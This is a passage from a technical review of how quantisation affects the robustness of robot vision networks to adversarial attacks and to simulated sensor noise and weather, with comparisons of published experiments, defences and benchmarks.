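Quantisation could appear to protect the network in tests that use only ZOO, Square and DeepFool. Under AutoAttack it appears to make little difference, since the 32-bit network kept 7.1 per cent under the same attack. The low scores are stronger evidence, because each one comes from images that do fool the 8-bit network, whereas a high score may only mean that the attack failed to find such images. Costa and Pinto also tuned each attack on the 32-bit network and reused the settings, which may not have suited the 8-bit version.

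An attack's search can also fail at full precision. Boundary and GeoDA left the 32-bit person detector at its clean accuracy of 91.3 per cent, although AutoAttack reduced the same network to 1.3 per cent.

### Gradient masking in the measurements

Square-L∞ worked 52 percentage points better when its images were made for a different network than when they were made for the target network. This unexpected result is a typical sign of gradient masking. ZOO shows the same pattern more clearly. It found no successful alterations when run directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, but the images it made for the 32-bit network cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6 per cent.

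Costa and Pinto looked for the cause by changing pixel values slightly and recording how the output responded. On average, 70.2 per cent of the estimated gradient values were zero for the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, 72.7 per cent for the 16-bit version and 88.2 per cent for the 8-bit version. An attacker who tests small changes therefore learns which way to adjust about 30 per cent of the pixel values at 32 bits and 12 per cent at 8 bits. A change that crosses a rounding threshold can instead make the estimated gradient far too large.

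In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained 1- to 4-bit classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They quantised only the weights in some networks and both weights and activations in others. On CIFAR-10, the ZOO attack reduced the accuracy of every weight-only network to zero, while the networks with quantised activations as well kept between 56 and 83 per cent accuracy.

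Those networks were no harder to fool when the attack used a better search. Bernhard and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a gradient that ignores the rounding step, which reduced the networks' accuracy to between 5 and 11 per cent. SPSA, a query-based attack designed for noisy functions, reduced the accuracy of the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks to zero. Only the 1-bit network kept some accuracy under SPSA, at 16 per cent, and its clean accuracy was already ten points lower than the full-precision network's.

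Masking also weakens one of Costa and Pinto's main conclusions, that images lie further from a class boundary in a low-precision network. They rely partly on the Boundary attack, which needed an average change of length 1.38 to fool the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and only 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. But the changes in the transferred AutoAttack images had an average length of only 0.17, and the 8-bit network got about 90 per cent of those images wrong. Most images must therefore have a misclassified version much closer than the Boundary attack found. The larger distance shows that the 8-bit network is harder to search, which helps against an attacker with few queries but not against one who can copy the original network.

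### What makes an attack transfer

The table suggests two reasons why only some adversarial images transfer from 32 to 8 bits. One is how far an attack moves an image past the decision boundary. DeepFool, Boundary, GeoDA and Carlini–Wagner-L2 all minimise the change to the original image, so if rounding shifts the boundary even slightly, many of their images fall back on the correct side. AutoAttack can use its whole perturbation allowance. Its perturbations were about the same size as Boundary's (0.17 against 0.19), but the 8-bit network's accuracy was 9.8 per cent on its images and 69.7 per cent on Boundary's.

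Bernhard and colleagues saw the same thing when they changed the goal of a single attack. Except with 1-bit networks, Carlini–Wagner images transferred better between bit-widths when they had to fool the source network by a clear margin, which required altering the images more.

The other reason is that the image is rounded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the reported limits imply, DeepFool typically changed CIFAR-10 pixels by about 0.4 of a grey level and AutoAttack by about 0.8. Costa and Pinto converted the attacked images to 8 bits for the 8-bit network, which would erase many of DeepFool's changes before the first layer. Saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files would have a similar effect on a 32-bit network, so part of DeepFool's apparent failure may have little to do with the network's precision. The shift in the boundary still matters, because the 16-bit network, whose input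 format is far finer than 8 bits, kept 46.1 per cent accuracy under transferred DeepFool, against 6.6 per cent for the 32-bit network.

Costa and Pinto, like Bernhard and colleagues, propose as a further cause that quantisation changes the gradient's direction. Both groups measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for gradients at right angles. In Costa and Pinto's measurements, the 32-bit and 8-bit gradients had a similarity of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and person detection and 0.99 on the coffee images. But AutoAttack transferred almost completely in the two tasks with zero similarity, leaving 9.8 and 2.2 per cent accuracy, so misaligned gradients may make transfer harder but do not prevent it.

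### Does compression help or harm?

Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether quantisation makes networks easier to attack. Costa and Pinto contrast Lin and colleagues, who found that it does, with Duncan and colleagues (2020), who found that it makes them more robust. Both groups nonetheless found that rounding removes small disturbances and enlarges big ones, so studies will tend to find that quantisation helps against faint attacks and does harm against strong ones.

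In most of the early transfer tests, the attacker's network also had the same architecture as the target. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) varied architecture and bit-width together. It tested attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 16 grey levels, using two sizes of a common classifier, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

When both networks were ResNet-18, a mismatch in precision hindered the attack. Adversarial images computed on the 32-bit version fooled the 8-bit version 99.0 per cent of the time and the 2-bit version 85.4 per cent. When the architectures differed, a low-precision substitute (the network used to compute the attack) usually worked better. Attacks from a 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 networks of various bit-widths 85.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 93.5 per cent for attacks from a 2-bit ResNet-34. When ResNet-18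 was the substitute and ResNet-34 the target, the average was 79.2 per cent with a 32-bit substitute and 83.0 per cent with a 2-bit one, although the 2-bit substitute did slightly worse against the 32-bit and 8-bit targets.

Yang and colleagues then built a substitute that alternates between coarse and full-precision activations, so that an attack has to work on both. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, this method raised the average attack success rate against eleven quantised networks from 56.0 to 79.0 per cent with one substitute and from 42.5 to 81.4 per cent with another. The gradients of the improved ResNet-34 substitute were still far from parallel to those of its targets, with an average similarity of 0.125, compared with 0.118 for the ordinary version.

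How engineers quantise a network probably also affects whether attacks transfer to it. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit-width and found that most attacks transferred poorly between them, even with pixel changes of about 8 grey levels. Costa and Pinto rounded one finished network, and AutoAttack transferred to the 8-bit version with changes limited to about one grey level. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the quantisation method caused the difference, but this is plausible because a rounded copy inherits the original's decision boundaries, while a newly trained network learns its own. If this explanation is right, a robot that runs an 8-bit copy of a public network is highly vulnerable to attacks developed on the original.

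### Why patches survive quantisation

A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it can change activations by much more than a rounding step. Rounding to 4 bits usually erases a change of 0.008 in an activation, but it only turns a change of 3 into 2.8 or 3.2. The 4-bit network therefore receives almost the same false signal as the full-precision network.

In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) computed patches on 32-bit networks and pasted them into images given to quantised versions of those networks. The table shows how often patches made with two published methods, LAVAN and DPR, caused an error. On CIFAR-10, the patch measured 6 × 6 pixels, or 3.5 per cent of the image.

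| Network and images | Patch method | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | LAVAN | 89.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | LAVAN | 89.1% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | DPR | 83.5% | 59.3% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Quantisation barely weakened the patches on the small images, but on ImageNet, patches from a 32-bit network succeeded 24 to 29 percentage points less often against its 8-bit version. Guesmi and colleagues conclude that quantisation fails to disrupt patches effectively. That is fair for a safety case, since a patch that still works on half of all images is a serious threat, but the ImageNet results also show that quantisation can make a network noticeably harder to fool. The method of attack matters too. One kind of patch fooled an 8-bit CIFAR-10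 network 82.4 per cent of the time, while another fooled it only 41.8 per cent of the time.

Two further measurements fit the idea of a strong local signal. In the first three convolutional layers, the patch produced a bright spot of activity at its own position at every precision from 32 bits down to 2. The gradients of the 32-bit and quantised networks were also more similar for patched images than for images with faint changes, although the similarity for patched images was still only 0.284 at 8 bits.

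The patches also worked when shifted or rotated, which would matter on a robot. Guesmi and colleagues shifted the patch by up to 18 pixels in each direction or rotated it by up to 30 degrees, and its success rate against the 2-bit ResNet-56 stayed at 70 per cent or above. However, these tests only edited image files, and a printed patch would also have to work at different distances, under different lighting and when captured by a camera.

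### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training of the network. Ordinary training chooses the weights *w* that give the smallest average error on clean images. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem instead:

min over *w* of the average of [ max over *d* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) ]

The inner maximization finds the alteration *d* within the chosen limit that causes the most error, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. Costa and Pinto used ten PGD steps and a limit of 0.008, or about two grey levels. The ten extra passes through the network make each update take roughly eleven times as much computation, but only during training, before the network reaches the robot.

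They also tried two variants. Ensemble adversarial training uses attacks from other networks, and Sinkhorn adversarial training is meant to keep the network's internal responses to clean and attacked images close together. A fourth training method, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened class scores of a first. Engineers use a similar technique to produce smaller networks, but the aim here is to make the output less sensitive to the input. The last two rows of the table are filters that clean the image before the network receives it. All figures are for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network.

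| Defence | Clean images | Transferred AutoAttack | Transferred Carlini–Wagner-L∞ | Direct Square-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 67.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | 54.0% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 47.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 40.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
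| Feature squeezing (filter) | 83.0% | 70.6%* | 71.4%* | 73.8%* |
| Pixel Defend (filter) | 84.9% | 55.2%* | 58.6%* | 71.7%* |

\* The attack images date from before the filter was in place.

PGD and Sinkhorn adversarial training protected the networks against AutoAttack when its changes were limited to 0.004, which is about one grey level and half the size of those used in training. The Carlini–Wagner changes were stronger, and accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Ensemble adversarial training did not protect against either attack.

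Defensive distillation appeared to protect the network from AutoAttack but not from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed changes to the images no larger than those that defeated the undefended network. Distillation therefore probably blocked AutoAttack's search without removing the network's errors. PGD adversarial training, in contrast, forced the attacker to make changes about two and a half times as large.

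In the Square-L2 column, the 8-bit network scored lower under direct attack after adversarial training (54.0 per cent) than with no defence (67.8 per cent). Costa and Pinto do not discuss this odd result. The most likely explanation is that the undefended network's gradient masking hindered the attack's search, which made its score too high.

The loss of clean accuracy from PGD adversarial training varied widely between tasks. The 8-bit coffee network lost one point, falling to 96.0 per cent, while the 8-bit person detector fell from 91.0 to 78.5 per cent, which more than doubled its error rate on unattacked images. Under transferred AutoAttack, the adversarially trained detector kept 81.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.2 per cent for the undefended one. Under transferred Carlini–Wagner, it still fell to 42.6 per cent, which is worse than random guessing between two answers. A robot working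 near people would make many more ordinary mistakes if it used this detector, in exchange for resistance to a faint digital attack that it may never face.

Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. This rule is lenient: a person detector can be wrong on 29 per cent of images and still pass, and the 73.2 per cent in the table counts as a success. By this standard, every training method that protected a 32-bit network against an attack also protected its 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and some methods worked only at low precision. Post-training quantisation to 8 bits reduced the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy by less than half a point, so the losses that Song and colleagues found at very low precision did not appear here.

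### Filters and voting networks

Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels. It succeeded, by the 20-point rule, against every attack on CIFAR-10 and person detection. On the coffee images, it left the 8-bit network with only 14.4 per cent accuracy under transferred AutoAttack. Costa and Pinto note that the attacks on the coffee images altered far more pixels, so smoothing mixed altered pixels with each other. AutoAttack's perturbation limit was also more than twice as high there.

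Filters that protected 32-bit networks did not always protect 8-bit ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the GeoDA attack with the Pixel Defend filter was 78.8 per cent for the 32-bit network but only 37.5 per cent for the 8-bit one, where GeoDA had made larger changes to the images.

With feature squeezing, the clean accuracy of the 8-bit person detector rose from 91.0 to 96.6 per cent. This result calls for caution because a filter that discards detail would normally reduce accuracy somewhat, and Costa and Pinto do not explain the gain.

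The larger weakness is that Costa and Pinto never tested the filters against an adaptive attack. They made all the attack images for undefended networks and then passed them through the filters, because input filters can cause gradient masking. But Square, Boundary and GeoDA use no gradients and could have been run against the filter and the network together. The experiment therefore measures only how well a filter removes an attack by someone who does not know the filter is there. Other researchers had already broken reduced colour depth as a defence.

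Hardware limits rule out some of these defences. Those that change only the training add no computation on the robot, so any microcontroller that can run the original network can use them. Costa and Pinto judge that feature squeezing can run on an Arm Cortex-M chip if the chip has hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. They suggest combining it with adversarial training at a "probably insignificant" overhead, which is an estimate rather than a measured time. Pixel Defend, which rebuilds the image with a second neural network, needs more than two million parameters, too many for the few megabytes of memory on such a chip.

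Weak transfer between separately trained networks suggests another defence, a vote among networks of different bit-widths. Bernhard and colleagues combined a 32-bit network with 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions. For CIFAR-10, they accepted an answer only if at least four of the five networks agreed, and for the house numbers, only if all five did. When the attacker used one of three iterative attacks on the 32-bit network to create adversarial images, the vote rejected or correctly classified 41 to 60 per cent of them on CIFAR-10 and at least 80 per cent on the house numbers.

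The vote also gave no answer on 13 per cent of clean images. At that rate, a drone that processes 48 frames per second would get no estimate for about six of them, and it would have to run five networks on every frame. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements its networks.

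## Benchmarks of simulated sensor noise and weather

Robots will encounter noise, blur and rain even if nobody attacks them. Testing a network in every kind of real weather would take years, so researchers use software to degrade clean recordings and score the network against the original labels. Since 2025, several groups have run such tests on quantised networks. Quantisation often increases the performance lost to corruption, by an amount that depends on the bit-width and the type of corruption. A remedy that helps with poor contrast may do little for noise.

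### How a corruption benchmark is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (photon) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

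Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph. Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error for one corruption is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

where *E* is the tested network's error rate at each severity and *A* is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

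Suppose a network misclassifies 30, 36, 42, 52 and 65 per cent of images as fog thickens, while AlexNet misclassifies 50, 57, 64, 72 and 82 per cent. The sums are 225 and 325, so the network's corruption error for fog is 69 per cent. If the two networks misclassify 24 and 44 per cent of clean images, fog adds 105 points to each sum. The relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error from each rate before dividing, is then 100 per cent. The network's lower corruption error therefore reflects its higher accuracy on clean images rather than greater robustness to fog.

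ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 per cent, well below AlexNet's 100, yet the relative measure suggested that robustness itself had declined slightly between the two designs. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, had a slightly lower error rate than AlexNet on clean images (41.8 against 43.5 per cent) but a higher mCE of 104.4, with a corruption error of 134 for JPEG compression. A robot engineer comparing only clean accuracy would have chosen SqueezeNet over AlexNet and got a less robust network, though this is only one example of a compact network.

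The mCE also gives every corruption equal weight. An orchard robot encounters low sun far more often than frosted glass, so its engineers need the score for each corruption.

### Lidar and combined sensors

Camera corruptions make little sense for lidar, which returns points in space. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore simulates eight other corruptions on recordings from cars: fog, wet ground, snow, motion, missing beams, crosstalk between sensors, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a change of sensor. It uses three severity levels instead of five.

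Their fog simulation models the physics of the laser pulse. Fog multiplies the strength of the echo from an object at distance *R* by e^(−2*αR*), where *α* is the attenuation coefficient and the 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. If *α* is 0.01 per metre, 37 per cent of the echo remains at 50 metres and 14 per cent at 100. The fog also reflects some light, and where that reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the simulation moves the point to a false position.

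Kong and colleagues tested 34 models. Newer models scored higher on clean data but did not keep a larger share of that score under corruption. Models that divide space into small cubes were more robust than those that project the points onto a flat image. This is a drawback for small robots, because flat-image models need no three-dimensional operations and so suit modest hardware better.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors that combine lidar with several cameras. The table shows the percentage of its detection score on clean data that each detector kept under corruption, averaged over three severities. The last column averages all ten corruptions in the benchmark.

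| Detector | Fewer lidar beams | Fog | Darkness | Missing cameras | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 78.6 | 80.6 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 86.5 |
| SparseFusion | 68.9 | 76.7 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| BEVfusion | 67.6 | 75.2 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 83.0 |
| TransFusion | 63.3 | 75.4 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 82.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 65.5 | 58.3 | 92.9 | 84.2 | 79.5 |

Losing lidar beams did much more damage than darkening or dropping camera images, although the test was severe, cutting the beams from 32 to 16, 8 and finally 4. TransFusion, which uses only the lidar points to start its search for objects, lost the most performance. A second sensor therefore protects a robot only if the network can work without the first. CMT was trained with a sensor randomly withheld, which probably explains part of its lead, but Beemelmanns and colleagues caution that nobody has shown whether this training would help other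 designs.

### Robot scenes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, now help some robots find objects and plan. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboStressBench* that digital noise and blur are only part of what makes a scene hard for a robot to see. Their benchmark of about 7,200 items covers four physical causes of difficulty: material (such as a transparent cup), viewpoint, lighting and geometry (such as a tool hidden in clutter). Some images are real, and others are ordinary pictures edited with software to add the difficulty.

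The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered 58.1 per cent of questions correctly. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, closer in size to what a robot could run on board, reached 49.8 per cent. These totals alone do not measure robustness, because some questions would be hard in any light. Comparing accuracy on the same questions before and after editing is more informative. The Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3 to 40.1 per cent. InternVL3.5 fell only from 10.0 to 9.9 per cent, because its accuracy was already low.

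Wu and colleagues also tried correcting the images. One model identifies the main difficulty, an image editor alters the picture to reduce it, and the first model then answers using the original and edited pictures. Accuracy rose from 43.2 to 49.0 per cent. The method needs an image-generating model and at least two further steps per picture, so it might suit a robot that pauses to plan but not one steering at 30 frames per second. The editor can also add detail that was never in the scene.

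### Recti-Q: repairing a 4-bit classifier

Quantisation can reduce a network's accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) used post-training quantisation to reduce the weights of several classifiers to 4 bits. One was DeiT-small, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 79.85 to 78.94 per cent, while its accuracy on the most severe contrast change in ImageNet-C fell by 5.62 percentage points.

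Recti-Q leaves the quantised network alone and adds a small correction just before its output. Let *u* be the list of features that the network passes to its last layer, and *W* that layer's quantised weights. The corrected class scores are

*z* = *Wu* + (*α*/*r*)*BAu*

Matrix *A* compresses the features to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those into a correction for each class. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Because *B* starts at zero, the corrected network initially gives the same outputs as the quantised network. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues used *r* = 64 and *α* = 16, and trained the correction on 5 per cent of the clean ImageNet training images, without any corrupted images. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity.

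| Network and corruption | 32-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with Recti-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 36.52% |
| DeiT-small, Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 29.30% |
| DeiT-small, shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 26.67% |
| DeiT-small, impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 29.19% |
| ResNet-50, impulse noise | 19.83% | 19.68% | 27.04% |

The correction recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to quantisation under contrast change, but only a tenth or less under the three kinds of noise. The corrected network was still wrong on about 70 per cent of the noisy images. Quantisation reduced accuracy most under these corruptions, so they overstate the typical loss.

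The ResNet-50 row has the largest gain from Recti-Q, seven points, but it is weak evidence about quantisation. The network's file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, whereas DeiT-small's shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 MB. ResNet-50's saving is about what quantising the final layer alone would give, which suggests that nearly all of the network stayed at 32 bits. Some of the gain in the other rows may therefore also come from retraining the output layer rather than from correcting rounding errors. Adding the same correction to the 32-bit networks would have shown whether it does.

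Correction at the output layer can recover only limited accuracy. At 3 bits, it raised DeiT-small's average accuracy over the four corruptions from 12.05 to 14.24 per cent. At 2 bits, clean accuracy fell to 4.61 per cent and the correction made almost no difference.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not time the method on a robot's computer. They infer from the number of operations that it adds negligible computing time, which is reasonable because the correction needs about 89,000 multiplications for DeiT-small, against billions in the rest of the network. It adds 0.34 MB to the file. The 6 kB update they propose sending to robots by radio is a smaller version, for a task with far fewer classes. They also did not measure how much 4-bit weights speed up or slow down the network on an embedded computer. They quantised only the weights, so an integer-only chip could not run the network in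 this form.

### Quantised object detectors on degraded images

Robots need to locate objects more often than they need to classify whole images. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tests five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It compares 32-bit and 16-bit versions with two kinds of 8-bit post-training quantisation: dynamic, which chooses the range for each activation while the network runs, and static, which fixes the ranges in advance by running the network on 1,000 calibration images.

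The table compares the 32-bit detectors with the static 8-bit ones. The clean score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and places boxes more tightly around them. Each loss is a percentage of that detector's clean score. Light noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 grey levels, and medium noise 35 to 55.

| Size | Clean score, 32-bit / 8-bit | Loss to light noise, 32-bit / 8-bit | Loss to medium noise, 32-bit / 8-bit |
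|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 / 0.333 | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% |
| Small | 0.476 / 0.411 | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% |
| Medium | 0.523 / 0.485 | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% |
| Large | 0.535 / 0.508 | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% |
| Extra-large | 0.551 / 0.520 | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% |

Static 8-bit quantisation made every detector more sensitive to noise, but network size had a larger effect. The nano detector lost about 60 per cent of its score in medium noise at either precision, twice as much as the extra-large one at 32 bits. Small robots carry small networks, so noisy cameras are likely to affect them most. Medium blur lowered scores less, by 11 to 15 per cent, and quantisation did not consistently increase the loss. Low contrast and JPEG compression mostly lowered scores by under 2 per cent.

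Karimov and colleagues then calibrated the static detectors on a mix of clean and degraded images, hoping that the fixed ranges would suit both. This changed almost nothing for the four smaller sizes, with two exceptions under light noise. The large detector's loss fell from 18.4 to 12.9 per cent, and the medium detector's rose from 17.2 to 22.0 per cent.

Mixed calibration improved the extra-large detector's score only in medium noise, from about 0.34 to 0.36. The detector's loss relative to its clean score fell in both light noise (from 12.5 to 9.6 per cent) and medium noise (from 34.7 to 28.1 per cent), but mixed calibration had also lowered the clean score from 0.520 to 0.503. A lower clean score makes the same noisy score look like a smaller loss. In light noise, multiplying out the losses gives a score of about 0.455 with either calibration. The two calibrations also tie under blur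 and on a set of mixed degradations.

All the timing was done on a desktop RTX 2070 graphics card, where 8-bit numbers were no faster than 16-bit ones. The nano detector took 2.6 milliseconds at 8 bits and 2.2 at 16, and the 16-bit version lost almost no accuracy. Dimitrovski and colleagues found a similarly small speed gain on a Jetson. On such hardware, using 16 bits would avoid the extra sensitivity to noise with little loss of speed, but this isn't an option on chips that handle only integers.

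### How realistic the noise is

Most of these tests add noise to finished photographs. Karimov and colleagues drew it from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread for bright and dark pixels. A camera sensor behaves differently. According to *SNIC* (2025), photon noise depends on the light, while read noise is present even in a completely dark image. For a pixel with true signal *x*, *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) gives the variance as

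*σ*² = *a* + *bx*

where *a* is the read noise and *b* sets the strength of the photon noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by 100, or 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10 per cent. A pedestrian in shadow is therefore noisier, relative to the signal, than the sunlit wall behind. Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere misses this. Read noise can also produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts, and *LiteKD-Net* (2026) models it with a heavier-tailed distribution.

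The camera's processing then changes the noise again. Filling in missing colours spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours, and a noise filter can turn fine grain into soft blotches. *ELVIS* (2025), which simulates dark video, includes photon, read, rounding and banding noise but leaves out these artefacts because they vary between camera processors. Engineers with access to the robot can reproduce them by adding noise to RAW images and passing the images through the robot's own image processor. To match the camera's noise, they can photograph a static scene many times and estimate *a* and *b* from the variation.

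Scores on separate images also do not show whether errors persist over time. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 20 per cent of frames. If the cause is random noise that is independent in each frame, five misses in a row occur about three times in 10,000, and a tracker can bridge most shorter gaps. If the cause is dirt on the lens or a fixed pattern in the sensor, the detector may miss the obstacle in all five frames.

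Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-P approximates video with sequences of more than 30 slightly altered frames and measures how often the network's answer changes. Its noise is still independent from frame to frame, and a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as perfectly stable. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robots, adds hot pixels and fixed-pattern noise. It combines fixed-pattern and read noise in a single random term, so if a tester redraws that term for each frame, the fixed pattern no longer persists across frames.

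Image statistics are also a poor guide to how much harm a corruption will do. *RCP-Bench*, a benchmark for vehicles that share camera information, compared histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise changed the histograms least but greatly reduced accuracy. Gaussian noise lowered the AttFuse detector's score by 75 per cent relative to clean images, whereas reducing the number of colours visibly changed the histogram and lowered the score by 30 per cent. The accompanying text also lists snow among the least harmful corruptions, but the benchmark's table shows that snow lowered AttFuse's score by 83 per cent.

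A likely reason is that a histogram ignores where the pixels are. Noise that brightens some pixels and darkens others leaves the histogram similar, but it disturbs the differences between neighbouring pixels that a network's first layers use to find edges. An on-board monitor that measures only average brightness or contrast could therefore miss noise that has already disabled the detector.

### Does resistance to noise bring resistance to attack?

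In theory, robustness to adversarial inputs and robustness to noise are linked for faint changes spread over a whole image, but the link does not hold across different kinds of network when only part of the image is damaged. *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on.

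In the first test, Gaussian noise of medium severity covered about half of each image, in square blocks. Inside the noisy blocks, the transformer SegFormer-B1 labelled 60.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 40.3 per cent for the convolutional network DeepLabV3-ResNet, whose layers mostly combine neighbouring pixels. With snow, neither type of network was consistently more accurate inside the affected blocks.

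The models' ranking reversed under adversarial attack. A white-box attack changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels within a central square of 100 × 100 pixels, and the researchers scored only the pixels outside it. Accuracy there fell from 73 to 25 per cent for a transformer, while DeepLabV3-ResNet lost much less. Both results probably arise because a transformer relates distant parts of an image. It can use clean regions to interpret noisy ones, but an attacker can use the same connections to spread an error from a small region to the rest.

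The attack figures are a worst case that no single attacked image produces, because Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran three attacks per image and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three succeeded. Each attack after the first targeted pixels the earlier ones had missed. A real patch would probably do less damage.

Averaging the outputs of a transformer and a convolutional network kept most of the resistance to attack and improved the resistance to noise, even when the attacker targeted the combination. This requires running both networks on every frame. The experiments used server-class A100 graphics processors, so it is unknown whether a robot's onboard hardware could handle the load.

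Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated, still made predictions considerably steadier under ordinary noise and blur. Such a defence may therefore be worth keeping for its effect on noise, as long as nobody relies on it to stop attackers.

### Training on degraded data

Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images, so the network learns to produce the same output with and without the noise. Like adversarial training, it adds no computation on the robot.

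Training on simulated corruptions may not improve robustness to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur did not protect against others, and Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise made networks perform worse in fog. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the benchmark's own corruptions, because a network would then score well without being robust to corruptions that were not simulated. This advice applies to comparisons between methods. An engineer who has measured the noise of a particular robot's camera has good reason to train on that noise, and should then test on real recordings.

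Withholding data during training can work as well as adding noise. In *RCP-Bench*, a method that randomly withheld other vehicles' information during training raised AttFuse's clean score from 36.1 to 45.2 and its average corrupted score from 22.4 to 27.6, with the same adaptation to the test data in each case. Kong and colleagues similarly propose training lidar models to depend less on point density.

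### Adapting the network on the robot

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to current conditions using unlabeled incoming images. The simplest methods update the statistics the network uses to normalize its activations. Others, such as Tent, also change some weights to make the network's predictions more confident. This requires computing gradients by backpropagation, so it takes more time and memory than inference alone.

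Adaptation adds considerable computing time on small computers. *Tempora* (2026) timed adaptation of a small classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5, where ordinary inference took 487 milliseconds per batch. Gradient-based methods took about 2.7 to 6.1 times as long, or between 1.3 and 3 seconds. On a desktop graphics card, they took only about 1 to 3 times as long as ordinary inference. A robot could adapt occasionally instead of on every frame. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested this on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano. With 512 images to learn from, the SHOT method raised accuracy to 2.25 times its unadapted level and needed only 8 per cent more peak memory on the Raspberry Pi.

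Many adaptation methods did poorly, however, when they had few images or when the images did not include every category. Robots often face these conditions. For example, a warehouse robot that adapts during an hour among cardboard boxes may become worse at recognising people. Adaptation can also do harm under ordinary benchmark conditions. In one comparison on ResNet-50, *NEO* (2025) found that every competing method made the network less accurate. NEO's own method, which only re-centres the features before the last layer, improved accuracy.

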